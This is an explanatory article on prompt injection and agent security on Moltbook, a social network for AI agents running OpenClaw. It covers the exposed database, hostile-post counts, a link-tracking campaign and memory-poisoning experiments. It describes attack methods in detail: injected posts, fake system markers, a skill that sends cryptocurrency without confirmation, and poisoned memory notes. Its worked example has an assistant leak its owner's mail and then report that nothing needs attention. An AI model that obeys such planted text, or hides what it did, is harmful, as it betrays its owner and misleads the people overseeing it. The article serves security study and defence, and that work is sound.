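# Prompt Injection and Agent Security on Moltbook, Matt Schlicht's Social Network for AI Agents

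## How does Moltbook work, and what did Simon Willison warn about?

Moltbook is an internet forum on which AI agents write the posts and people only read them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending email or running commands on a computer. The site looks much like Reddit, with agents posting in topic forums called submolts, replying in threads and voting. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as a technologist living south of Los Angeles. For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts by about 120,000 accounts in the 40 days to 9 March.

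Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who earlier called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot. The owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model such as Claude, and talks to it through a messaging app. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, the assistant can run any command on the machine, read and write files, use network services, and send messages to anyone if the owner has connected a messaging account. By default it runs commands without asking for approval.

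Moltbook depends on two of the assistant's features, skills and the heartbeat. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an owner can add to give the assistant new abilities. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the assistant to do recurring tasks without a request from its owner. In early versions, according to OpenClaw, the timer fired every 30 minutes by default, and each time the model received a prompt to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, and "follow it strictly".

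Simon Willison, who co-created the Django web framework and blogs about language models, described Moltbook two days after its launch. His post is the best record of how the site worked at the start and contains the best-known early warning about it.

### How an agent joins

1. The owner sends the agent a one-line message, which Moltbook's home page supplies. It contains a link to the site's skill file and a request to follow the instructions there.
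2. The agent opens the skill file and runs the commands in it. These create a folder and save four files from Moltbook's server: the skill file itself, a set of heartbeat instructions, a set of messaging instructions and a small file of package data.
3. The agent registers an account, for which it needs no prior login, and passes a claim link to its owner. The owner proves ownership with a post on X; Zerhoudi and colleagues also mention a check by email. From then on the agent identifies itself with an API token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as that account.
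4. The agent adds Moltbook to its own heartbeat checklist.

In the copy of the skill file that Willison quoted on 30 January, the new checklist entry applied if at least four hours had passed since the agent's last visit. The agent was then to fetch a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook, follow its instructions, and note the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's files and concluded that the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026.

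This interval is separate from OpenClaw's timer. Before the change, an assistant on the default setting woke eight times for every visit to Moltbook, but afterwards it could visit 48 times a day. OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, but according to its *Heartbeat migration*, a newly set up assistant still gets a default check that runs every 30 minutes in its main conversation.

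### The instruction file and the feed

Once an agent has joined Moltbook, it receives text from the site through two easily confused routes, the instruction file heartbeat.md and the feed of other accounts' posts and comments.

The agent is supposed to obey the instruction file, so whoever controls the site can give it instructions. That was Schlicht at first and Meta later, but it could also be anyone who broke into the server. Reading the file carefully before joining gives an owner little protection, because the agent downloads a fresh copy at every visit.

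Some evidence suggests that Moltbook's operator could steer the agents, though unevenly, by editing a text file. Around 1 March Moltbook rewrote heartbeat.md and added a line against posting merely because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616, and they attribute the drop to that line. They had only four days of data from after the change and no comparison group, so other causes remain possible. The effect of an earlier edit is also hard to isolate. After Moltbook added a rule to the skill file banning cryptocurrency promotion in its largest forum, such posts fell by 83%, but their share of the forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because posting of every kind was falling. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist, and then comment upvotes rose only slightly.

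The feed is different because anyone with an account can write to it, and the agent is supposed to read posts there as information, not follow them as instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher at the security firm Wiz had obtained credentials that would let him pose as any agent, so for a time the name on a post was weak evidence of who wrote it. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, from the security company Irregular, treats the feed as the main structural problem. It also describes the danger of a rogue or hacked maintainer, and proposes cryptographic signatures so that owners can check where a skill comes from. Signatures do nothing about the feed, as the paper concedes, because a genuine Moltbook skill still brings in whatever strangers have written that day.

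Text from both routes reaches the model as part of the same input. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the owner's request, the software's standing instructions and any page the agent fetches all get "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a language model processes. Models are useful because they follow instructions they find in text, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source. OpenClaw's developers mark external content as untrusted, but the markers are more text for the model to process, and the developers rely on limits to the agent's tools for hard enforcement. The problem is harder on Moltbook because the agent has just followed instructions downloaded from the site when it starts to read the next download.

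A prompt injection is an attack that exploits this confusion, making the model follow text it was only meant to read as material. The injection is indirect when the attacker puts the text in a post, an email or a web page instead of sending it to the agent directly. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the attacker is a user trying to talk a model out of its own rules. The user is usually the victim of an indirect prompt injection.

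OpenClaw's security guidance lists a few phrases that owners should treat as warning signs in anything the assistant reads. The first is "Read this file/URL and do exactly what it says." Moltbook's joining message is almost the same. Following it isn't prompt injection, because the owner sends it, but the owner is authorising the assistant to follow instructions in a file that someone else can change.

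### Willison's post of 30 January

Willison (2026) mostly enjoyed Moltbook, and the warnings in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* take up a few sentences. He wrote that browsing the site was "so much fun". He called much of the agents' talk about consciousness "the expected science fiction slop", but he also found some posts useful, such as one agent's account of how it had learned to operate its owner's Android phone remotely.

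Willison's warning about Moltbook itself concerns the instruction file. After quoting the checklist entry, he remarked that with such a mechanism "we better hope" the site's owner "never rug pulls or has their site compromised". In cryptocurrency slang, a rug pull is when a project's founder wins people's trust and then cheats them. The remark is about Schlicht's server and does not mention hostile posts by other users.

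Because of the risk of prompt injection, Willison called OpenClaw and similar software his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after NASA had kept flying with seals it knew were faulty. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which each safe flight made the fault seem more acceptable. Willison expected the owners of personal agents to similarly take larger and larger risks "until something terrible happens". His forecast is hard to test in the short run, because a period without accidents would also fit the theory.

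Willison had not yet "been brave enough" to install OpenClaw himself. He thought the newest models were better at spotting and refusing malicious instructions, but "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". Some owners had bought a separate Mac Mini to run the assistant so that it could not wreck their main computer, but Willison pointed out that they were still connecting it to their private email. He ended by asking whether anyone could build a safe version.

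A few days later, Willison spoke more directly about the danger in the feed to *The New York Times*. Agents take in plain English from people and other bots, so either can coax them into malicious behaviour, according to the article, which Willison quotes in *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*.

### The lethal trifecta

When Willison wrote about the Mac Minis, he said that the "lethal trifecta" still applied. This is his June 2025 term for three conditions in a single agent: it can read private data, it takes in untrusted content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information to the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that cause such an agent to send private data to an outsider without authorisation, which is called data exfiltration.

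A typical OpenClaw assistant on Moltbook meets all three conditions. It has access to private data through its ordinary work, such as managing email. The feed is untrusted content because strangers write it. The assistant can communicate externally in several ways, including email and web requests, and Moltbook adds another by letting it post public comments. An agent on an empty machine with no connected accounts lacks the private data and is in much less danger.

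Irregular's analysts think the trifecta, read strictly, covers too little. Besides enabling data theft, an agent with the same access could spend money, delete files or write to people in its owner's name, and some of these actions don't require secret data to leave the machine.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, Ana runs OpenClaw on her laptop with the default settings. She has connected her mailbox and let the assistant join Moltbook. The timer fires while she is out.

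When the assistant's checklist shows that a visit to Moltbook is due, it downloads heartbeat.md and follows the steps, which include checking the feed. One post, by a stranger, includes a request for any agent that reads it to share certain information from its owner's email. The assistant has now been exposed to hostile text, but nothing has gone wrong yet, and a good model will probably treat the request as a curiosity or a trick.

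Suppose it does not. The assistant searches Ana's mailbox and puts what it finds in a comment under the post, both of which it has permission to do. It has now been compromised, because it has acted against its owner's interests, even though the attacker has not guessed a password or broken any software. The assistant then reports that nothing needs attention. OpenClaw hides such reports by default, so Ana sees nothing unusual in her chat window when she comes home.

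How likely an agent is to obey a malicious instruction depends on its model. In *Prompt injection*, a newer page of OpenClaw's documentation, the developers cite a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents. The attackers got Claude Opus 4.5 to do something harmful and conceal it in 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%. The developers add that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten it more than 80% of the time. Even a low rate can affect many agents on a forum, because many can read the same post. If the 0.5% rate held for a post that ten thousand agents read, fifty of them would obey it.

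If Ana's assistant has no access to her mailbox and nothing else private is on the machine, it may still follow the instructions in the post, but the attacker gets at most a foolish comment or some misuse of the Moltbook account. Ana also loses much of the reason for having an assistant. Running the assistant on a separate Mac Mini protects the files on her laptop, but the assistant can still reach her mailbox.

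If Ana's assistant can access her mailbox but not Moltbook, this post never reaches it. Strangers can still email it instructions, though, and one of Willison's own examples is an email addressed to the assistant instead of its owner. To remove untrusted content altogether, Ana would have to keep the assistant away from both strangers' mail and web pages. OpenClaw's developers suggest a weaker measure, in which a separate reader agent without tools summarises outside text and passes the summary to the assistant. The reader cannot leak the mailbox, but its summary could still include the attacker's request, so this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

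Finally, Ana could leave the mailbox and the feed connected but stop the assistant from sending data out. If it obeyed the hostile post and searched her mail, the results would stay on her laptop. Blocking email and comments would not be enough, because the assistant has to make web requests to read Moltbook, and Willison notes that any web request can carry stolen data, even one that only loads an image. Ana would have to restrict it to a fixed set of requests that only fetch the feed. The assistant could then no longer post, which is what Moltbook is built for, and a hostile post could still get it to delete her mail.

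### How memory can delay the harm

In the example everything happens within one heartbeat. It need not, because OpenClaw assistants have persistent memory: files in which the agent keeps notes, and which the software loads again in later sessions. (Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no memory across sessions, which does not fit OpenClaw's design.)

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, examined the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, which was current when Moltbook opened. Its heartbeat ran in the same session as the owner's chat, so anything the assistant read in the background stayed in its working context for the owner's next request, even though the owner had never seen it. When the assistant later saved notes from the session, that text could enter its long-term memory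 too. In the paper's opening scenario, an assistant reads an email that recommends a particular version of some software but contains no instructions. Days later, its owner asks it to install the software, and it picks that version as if it already knew which one to use. A false claim that the assistant accepted as true would be enough to cause this, without any prompt injection.

An instruction can also persist. Irregular points to the heartbeat checklist, a file the agent can edit. If the agent copies a request from a hostile post into that file, the request becomes a standing task and looks like the owner's own at every later heartbeat. The agent also edits the checklist for an innocent purpose when it joins Moltbook and adds the site to it.

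An agent can save what it reads and act on it later, so the parts of the trifecta do not have to be present at the same moment for an attack to work. Ana's assistant could read a post on Monday, when it has no access to her mail, save a note, and act on that note after she connects her mailbox on Thursday. Leaving Moltbook on Wednesday would not have helped, because the note is on her own disk. She would also have trouble tracing the leak to a post she never saw, which its author may have deleted by then.

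OpenClaw's developers have since restricted this route. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the software now records where memory comes from, does not automatically load files recorded as untrusted into context, and does not promote notes from untrusted sources into long-term memory. These protections depend on that record being accurate.

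## What attacks were found on Moltbook, and who could plant them?

A stranger needs a Moltbook account to attack Ana's assistant in the earlier example. In the site's first days, until the early hours of 1 February 2026, they didn't need even that, because anyone who searched the code of the site's web pages could find a key that gave access to the whole database.

### The exposed database

404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, published on 31 January, was the first public account of the hole. The hacker Jameson O'Reilly had found it and shown it to 404 Media, which confirmed it by changing his Moltbook account with his permission. The security firm Wiz found the hole independently, and its *Hacking Moltbook*, published on 2 February, gives a fuller account.

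Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. A site that uses Supabase normally puts a public key in the code it sends to every visitor's browser. This is safe as long as the site's owner also sets rules, known as row-level security, that limit which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules in force, so the public key gave every visitor an administrator's powers. O'Reilly said two database commands would have protected the tokens.

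Schlicht wrote on X on 30 January, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy, "I didn't write one line of code for @moltbook." He said he had a vision for the architecture and AI did the rest. Wiz partly blames this way of working, because AI coding tools do not yet handle access controls for developers. O'Reilly said experienced developers make similar mistakes. When O'Reilly offered to help with an earlier flaw, Schlicht replied that he was "just going to give everything to AI".

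The database held API tokens for about 1.5 million registered agents. Anyone who copied a token could control that agent's Moltbook account, but would still have needed a successful prompt injection to control the owner's computer. The database also held about 35,000 email addresses, 29,631 of them belonging to people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. The rest roughly match the 6,000 owners' addresses that Carrier Management (2026) reported. The database contained 4,060 private conversations between agents, and in some of them agents had shared keys for OpenAI accounts.

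Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per person. That average is probably misleading, because O'Reilly, in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, put the number of verified accounts at a little over 16,000. The typical owner therefore seems to have had about one agent, and most of the other agents were registrations that nobody had claimed. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes.

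The repair took about three hours and went in stages:

- At 22:06 UTC on 31 January, Wiz reported the hole to Moltbook.
- At 23:29, Moltbook closed the tables of agents, owners and administrators.
- At 00:13 on 1 February, it closed those with private messages, notifications, votes and follows.
- At 00:31, Wiz discovered that it could still change any post on the site. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44.
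- At 00:50, Wiz found more open tables, including the one with the early-access addresses. Moltbook closed them at 01:00.

Closing the database did not cancel tokens that someone had already copied. O'Reilly assumed that Moltbook had not replaced them, because doing so would have locked out every agent. Moltbook apparently replaced them soon afterwards. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site went offline for about 44 hours and had reset all tokens by the time it returned on 3 February.

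Agents also gave away secrets without any break-in. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) searched 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days and found API keys, passwords and the word sequences that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, all on public pages.

### What write access adds to prompt injection

A hostile post normally starts with no votes and an unfamiliar author's name, and competes with tens of thousands of others for readers. Someone who could edit the database could instead replace the text of a popular post, keeping its votes and its author's name. Wiz showed that such edits were possible by rewriting a live post without logging in.

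An attacker with stolen tokens could also post as a trusted account. O'Reilly gave the example of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI with 1.9 million followers on X. His agent's token was in the database with everyone else's. Telling an assistant to listen only to well-known accounts would not have protected its owner against this.

O'Reilly also described a subtler attack to Gizmodo. Agents read their own earlier posts and tend to trust them, so an attacker with an agent's token could plant instructions in its posting history and wait for the agent to read them. This works much like the poisoned notes described above, except that the text sits on Moltbook's server, so Ana could check every file on her laptop and find nothing wrong. O'Reilly did not report trying this attack.

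Wiz showed that it could change posts, but it did not show that outsiders could alter heartbeat.md or the site's other instruction files, so the exposure was not the server takeover that Willison had worried about. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media reported that anyone had used the exposure to plant an attack. But it weakens later research on the site's first days, because names, votes and the wording of posts from before the repair may not be genuine.

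### How much of the content was hostile?

Ordinary accounts also published plenty of hostile material through normal posts. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) examined 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts, dated 28 January to 13 February. It labelled 41,793 posts (18.28%) as harmful and placed only 3,378 (1.48% of all posts) in its malicious class.

A language model first separated benign posts from the rest, then divided the rest into toxic posts (harassment and insults), manipulative posts (covert pressure, such as false authority, invented urgency or appeals to fear) and malicious posts (such as scams, credential theft and harmful commands). A post that fit several classes went into the most serious one. Specialists then read about 400 posts from across the classes and refined the model's instructions where it performed poorly. They judged the labels reliable except in the manipulative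 class, where they disagreed with the model most often. A cybersecurity expert also reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious.

10a Labs warns that the manipulative class may be too broad for a forum of agents. The class makes up 29,449 of the harmful posts, about 70%, so its breadth greatly affects the headline figure of nearly one post in five. Its definition includes anti-human rhetoric, which is popular on Moltbook, but a manifesto against humanity need not contain any instructions for an assistant that reads it. Another 8,453 of the harmful posts are classed as toxic, and these are mostly rude. One post in 68 is a better estimate than the headline figure of how often an assistant would meet an attempt at theft or takeover.

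The malicious posts varied in how much damage they could do. The mildest tried to make agents upvote a post or follow an account, which would do the owner little harm. Some asked for API keys directly or used a trick to get them. Others offered a skill to install, which could have lasting effects because a skill stays on the owner's machine. Others promised free or cheap access to an expensive model if the agent sent its requests through a stranger's server, whose operator could then read every prompt and tamper with the answers. The most direct posts gave what looked like simple set-up steps but were commands that would run a stranger's code on the owner's computer.

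Many of these posts appeared in the same communities as real advice about tools and automation. That makes them hard to filter out, because legitimate set-up guides, including Moltbook's own, also contain commands for agents to run.

A large part of the spam came from very few accounts. On 31 January two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 posts in two campaigns, and 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both accounts. One campaign posted 4,999 copies of a slogan about trading upvotes in a single minute, at 16:06 UTC. The other campaign, of 1,884 posts, carried a prompt injection disguised as a hidden system instruction, which told agents to upvote and follow. Repetition on this scale inflates any count of hostile posts, but it also makes a given agent more likely to see one.

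The second campaign also suggests that 1.48% is not an exact measure of prompt injections. When 10a Labs grouped the malicious posts by meaning, the largest group held about 6% of them, or some 200. Unless the company removed duplicates first, it must have put most of the campaign's 1,884 nearly identical injections in a milder class. The malicious class also includes posts that don't target agents' tools, such as false predictions that civilisation will collapse.

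### Why the counts disagree

The much-repeated early figure of 506 prompt injections in 72 hours comes from Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), which the Norwegian researchers Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam completed on 31 January. The injections made up 2.6% of the 19,802 posts the researchers had collected, which were fewer than half of those then on the site. Sixty of the injections came from thehackerman and asked for upvotes and for followers for Hackerclaw.

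Riegler and Gautam do not explain how they decided that a post was an injection. They call such techniques "both effective and scalable", but they counted attempts, which show at most that agents were exposed to an injection, not that it worked. The activity in their data was also concentrated, with a single account writing 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands for other agents to run.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied a longer period of the same archive, nine days ending on 5 February. Their software searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments for fixed text patterns and flagged 15,915 attacks, of which only 3.7%, or roughly 590, were prompt injections. Riegler and Gautam had found almost as many in three days. The two studies probably define prompt injection differently, though attackers may also have suddenly lost interest. In a separate scan,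 Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, for example by telling them to ignore their earlier instructions, which is the textbook form of prompt injection.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt an agent to act. This measure covers any instruction, including a helpful guide to fixing a bug, so its closeness to 10a Labs' headline figure of 18.28% is a coincidence.

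### An attempt to move cryptocurrency

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attack in which an account used an emotional post as bait. In the post, an agent complained that its owner abused it and offered to reveal the owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. This gave other agents a reason to look at the account's other threads, which had prompt injections attached.

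The injections opened with a fake marker of importance to make a model more likely to read what followed as real instructions. They then told the agent to create a new skill that sends cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Keeping these commands out of the post that draws the crowd helps the attacker because a filter checking that post finds no commands there.

The attack could steal money only from agents with access to a wallet and permission to sign payments. Zenity Labs did not verify that any money moved, and could not tell whether a person or an agent had devised the scheme. Some agents recognised it and warned others in the comments.

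### Who wrote the posts?

Moltbook presented its posts as the work of AI agents, but in its first days it could not check whether they were. Wiz showed that a person could publish an "agent" post with a simple web request and no AI involved. People could also tell their agents what to write. Moltbook later added a verification test for agents, but 10a Labs notes that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, an April 2026 study of about 93% of some 2.4 million posts, could not determine which accounts were autonomous and which were directed or operated by a person.

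Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to tell from the timing of posts which accounts were autonomous and which were influenced by humans. He reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent by hand will do so at irregular times. For each account, he divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. He classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% were in between.

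These are shares of the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times. Li had to leave out the other 82%, and he had no accounts with known operators on which to test the method. It can err in both directions. A spammer's script on a timer looks autonomous, while an agent running without human input can look human-influenced if the site goes down. For example, if an agent posts eleven times, four hours apart except for one 44-hour gap, the mean interval is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12. The ratio is then 1.5, so the agent would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the gap. Moltbook's switch from four-hour to half-hourly visits on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, could have had a similar effect.

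Li checks the method mainly against the outage. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular rhythms, which he takes as a sign that people were reconnecting their agents by hand. But he attributes a later rise in regular posting to heartbeat-driven agents that needed no reconnection, which conflicts with a reset of every token. He also gives conflicting dates for the start of the outage. One is 31 January, but Wiz was still editing a live post in the early hours of 1 February.

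His evidence of coordinated posting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in his initial sample, almost all on 5 February, and when they commented on the same post they typically did so within seconds of each other. Zhang, Mei and colleagues cite four top-scoring posts as evidence that philosophical appeals to break free are the most effective attacks on agents. Three of those posts came from three of the same accounts, EnronEnjoyer, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Each had more than 580,000 points in a dataset with 27,269 agents, so the scores are more likely to reflect vote-rigging than persuasion.

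In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler takes a similar view of the site as a whole, describing people manipulating the bots and bots manipulating each other.

A hostile post poses the same risk to Ana whether a person typed it, a script copied it or another agent composed it, because her assistant receives the same words and has the same access to her mailbox. Proof that an AI agent wrote the post would not reduce the risk, because the agent's owner could have told it what to say.

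Who reads the posts matters much more. A script that only posts spam does not follow instructions in other posts and has no access to anyone's mailbox. If most of the 1.5 million accounts were scripts or abandoned registrations, the 17,000 owners in the database are a better guide to how many people were at risk at the time.

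## Did agents act on what they read?

Counts of hostile posts measure how often Moltbook exposed agents to attacks. Any compromise happens later, on the owner's computer, where people studying the forum can't see it. If an agent sent its owner's mail to a stranger's server, for example, Moltbook would have no record of it. Researchers have therefore either published posts that let them see agents react, or built private copies of the site and watched agents there.

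### A tracked link on the live site

The security company Zenity Labs ran the largest test on Moltbook itself. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* names the researchers as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, they published posts linking to a harmless page and logged each visitor's internet address. In under a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries.

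Getting agents to see the posts was harder than it looks from the totals. Cryptocurrency spam arrived in the main forum every few seconds, and Zenity gave two estimates of how long a new post stayed in view, one of under a minute and one of five to ten minutes. An agent that checks the feed every half hour has about a one-in-six chance of seeing a post that stays visible for five minutes. The researchers therefore used several accounts, varied their wording to get past Moltbook's ban on duplicates, and upvoted their own posts. One post had 35 upvotes, 14 of them from accounts they controlled.

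To choose the wording, Zenity's researchers had saved a copy of the feed, replaced one post with their draft, and pointed test agents at the copy. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models. They largely ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or downvoted anything that looked like spam. Posts written as stories, such as "I audited the Agent Mesh. Here is what I found," did better. Posts about heartbeats and skills also did better, probably because those words already appear in an agent's own instructions. Zenity gives no success rates for these tests.

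The campaign is good evidence that strangers' posts could get agents to open a web page, but it gives only a rough idea of how many did. Several agents on one server can share an address, and a laptop can use several addresses in a week. Zenity does not explain how it excluded people and crawlers from its count. It describes the visitors as "over 1,000 unique agents" in one passage and as "hundreds" in another. It also doesn't know how many agents saw the posts, so it can't calculate a success rate. If each address belonged to a different owner, the visitors would be about 6% of the 17,000 owners Wiz had counted earlier.

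Opening a link is also much less serious than leaking a mailbox. Assistants open web pages as part of their ordinary work, and an agent that has only opened a link has not yet harmed its owner. But the page could contain further instructions, which Moltbook could not filter. Zenity argues that an attacker could have used far more harmful instructions in the same way. It did not test this, and its own test agents had ignored crude ones. Zenity also sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming reading of the result.

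Newer models differ in how they respond to injections. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) studies attempts to manipulate agents, for example into paying out money. Adding a prompt injection to the attack raised one measure of vulnerability from 16.9% to 42.5% for GPT-6 but lowered it from 35.0% to 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think Opus became more defensive once it detected the injection. These attacks did not take place on a forum, so the percentages do not apply to Moltbook.

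### What agents wrote in reply

Manik and Wang's *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* sorted 5,712 public comments by keyword, counting a comment as a warning if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Posts that contained instructions drew a higher share of warnings than other posts did, and a slightly lower share of endorsements. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation among agents. However, most comments were neither warnings nor endorsements, and endorsements outnumbered warnings overall.

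Classifying replies by keyword is imprecise. If a post advises agents never to run unknown code and another agent agrees that doing so is unsafe, the reply counts as a warning against the post. At least 85% of the dataset's 39,026 posts had no comments.

Manik and Wang acknowledge that they had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. Even a perfect count of warnings would not show this, because an agent that runs a command from a post has no reason to mention it in a comment, and a warning may come after other agents have already followed the instruction.

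Zhang, Mei and colleagues report less reassuring results. Of the replies to posts they had classed as attacks, 17.0% treated the post as a serious philosophical position and only 7.5% were defensive. But many of those posts were manifestos, such as "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", and an agent can debate a manifesto without harming its owner. The replies are also a poor sample of agents, given that four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's data.

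### False information in a copy of Moltbook

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who had shown how OpenClaw's background reading gets into the owner's chat, also measured how often that reading misleads an agent. They built a private replica of Moltbook from the site's published code so that false posts wouldn't reach real assistants. Their five OpenClaw agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and differed only in personality: bold, cheerful, curious, wise or sceptical.

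The researchers wrote nine false posts. Three recommended a version of real software that has a known security flaw. Three favoured a fictional cryptocurrency service with a hidden weakness over a safer rival, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. None of the posts contained instructions for the agent, so they were misinformation, not prompt injection.

The experiments traced each false claim from exposure through memory to behaviour, meaning the advice that the agent later gave its owner.

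In the first experiment, the owner asked the question right after the heartbeat, in the same session. An agent counted as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or used the fake paper. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the post misled the bold agent in 61.1% of runs and the sceptical one in 16.7%. The 61% in the paper's summary is for the bold agent, the most easily misled of the five personalities. The average for all five was about 47%.

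Whether a post misled agents depended more on agreement in the comments than on who wrote it. A single comment expressing doubt was enough to break the consensus, and the post then misled agents far less often. So the warnings that Manik and Wang counted may protect later readers, even though they don't show what earlier readers did. An attacker can respond by using several accounts to post agreement in the thread, much as Zenity did with upvotes.

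Access to web search helped little in this experiment. Agents did not always search, and when they did, they sometimes still trusted the post. On the cryptocurrency questions, the bold agent did worse with search (91.7%) than without it (66.7%). The services were fictional, so there was no correction to find online. The percentages are consistent with only 12 runs per condition, which would make the gap three runs.

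The second experiment tested whether the false claim would survive into a new session. After the heartbeat, the researchers gave the agent unrelated tasks and then asked it to save its notes, in wording that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the whole session. They then asked the test question in a new session. A third experiment repeated this under more realistic conditions. The researchers placed the false post among 19 harmless ones in a growing feed instead of directing the agent to it, and they let OpenClaw trim older material from the agent's context as it normally does.

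| Request to save notes | Single post: saved | Single post: misled later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit review of the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

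These results are from runs without web search. With web search, the highest rate of later influence fell from 75.6% to 42.2% in the second experiment and from 17.8% to 11.1% in the third. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per condition, one for each pairing of an agent with a false post, so small differences mean little. For example, the drop in saving from 17.8% to 13.3% in the third experiment would be a difference of two runs.

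The third experiment is the closest to Ana's situation, and its rates are much lower than those in the paper's summary. The rates would be even lower for a typical false post, because the researchers always asked a question about the post's subject, and Ana may never ask one. But her assistant could visit Moltbook 48 times a day, and an attacker would choose subjects that many owners ask about.

The experiments used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A fix proposed on 16 February, which OpenClaw later adopted, removes a heartbeat from the session's record if the assistant found nothing to report. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues consider the fix only partial, because the assistant may still process its background reading in the same context as the owner's chat. They did not repeat their measurements on the fixed version.

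### A newer version and newer models

Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, tested OpenClaw 2026.5.2 with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on another local platform modelled on Moltbook. The attacker posted comments expressing an opinion, such as support for a brand or a politician, to try to make the agent repeat it later. With GPT-5.5, 91.0% of answers matched the attacker's opinion, up from 41.8% with a clean memory. For the other six models, the average rose from 17.9% to 97.9%.

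These rates depend on the owner also installing a skill that the attacker wrote. The skill summarises social media as advertised, but it also looks for comments with a hidden statistical pattern in the attacker's choice of synonyms. It saves those comments in a format that makes the agent likely to recall them. The skill passed the security scan on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill store, so an owner would have had no warning.

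A test without the hidden pattern and the special format better shows the effect of posts on their own. The researchers ran it only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model's answers matched the attacker's opinion 22% of the time for brands, compared with 27% when its memory was clean. The figures were 6% compared with 45% for celebrity rumours, 3% compared with 8% for politics, and 13% compared with 6.5% for public figures. Only the answers about public figures moved in the attacker's direction. The comments therefore had little effect in a busy feed unless a malicious skill picked them out.

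A model's existing knowledge also affects whether it accepts what it reads. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 saved records supporting well-known conspiracy claims about historical events, it accepted only 28% of the claims. After they replaced the recognisable names with invented ones, the rate rose to 63%. An attacker would therefore be more likely to succeed with a claim about an obscure product or a matter of taste than with a famous falsehood.

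### Can an attack spread from agent to agent?

An attack would be much more dangerous if each agent that fell for it passed it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages designed to spread this way. Some promoted an ideology, and others asked for an action, such as deleting files or running an unknown installation script. A language model rewrote the messages over many rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

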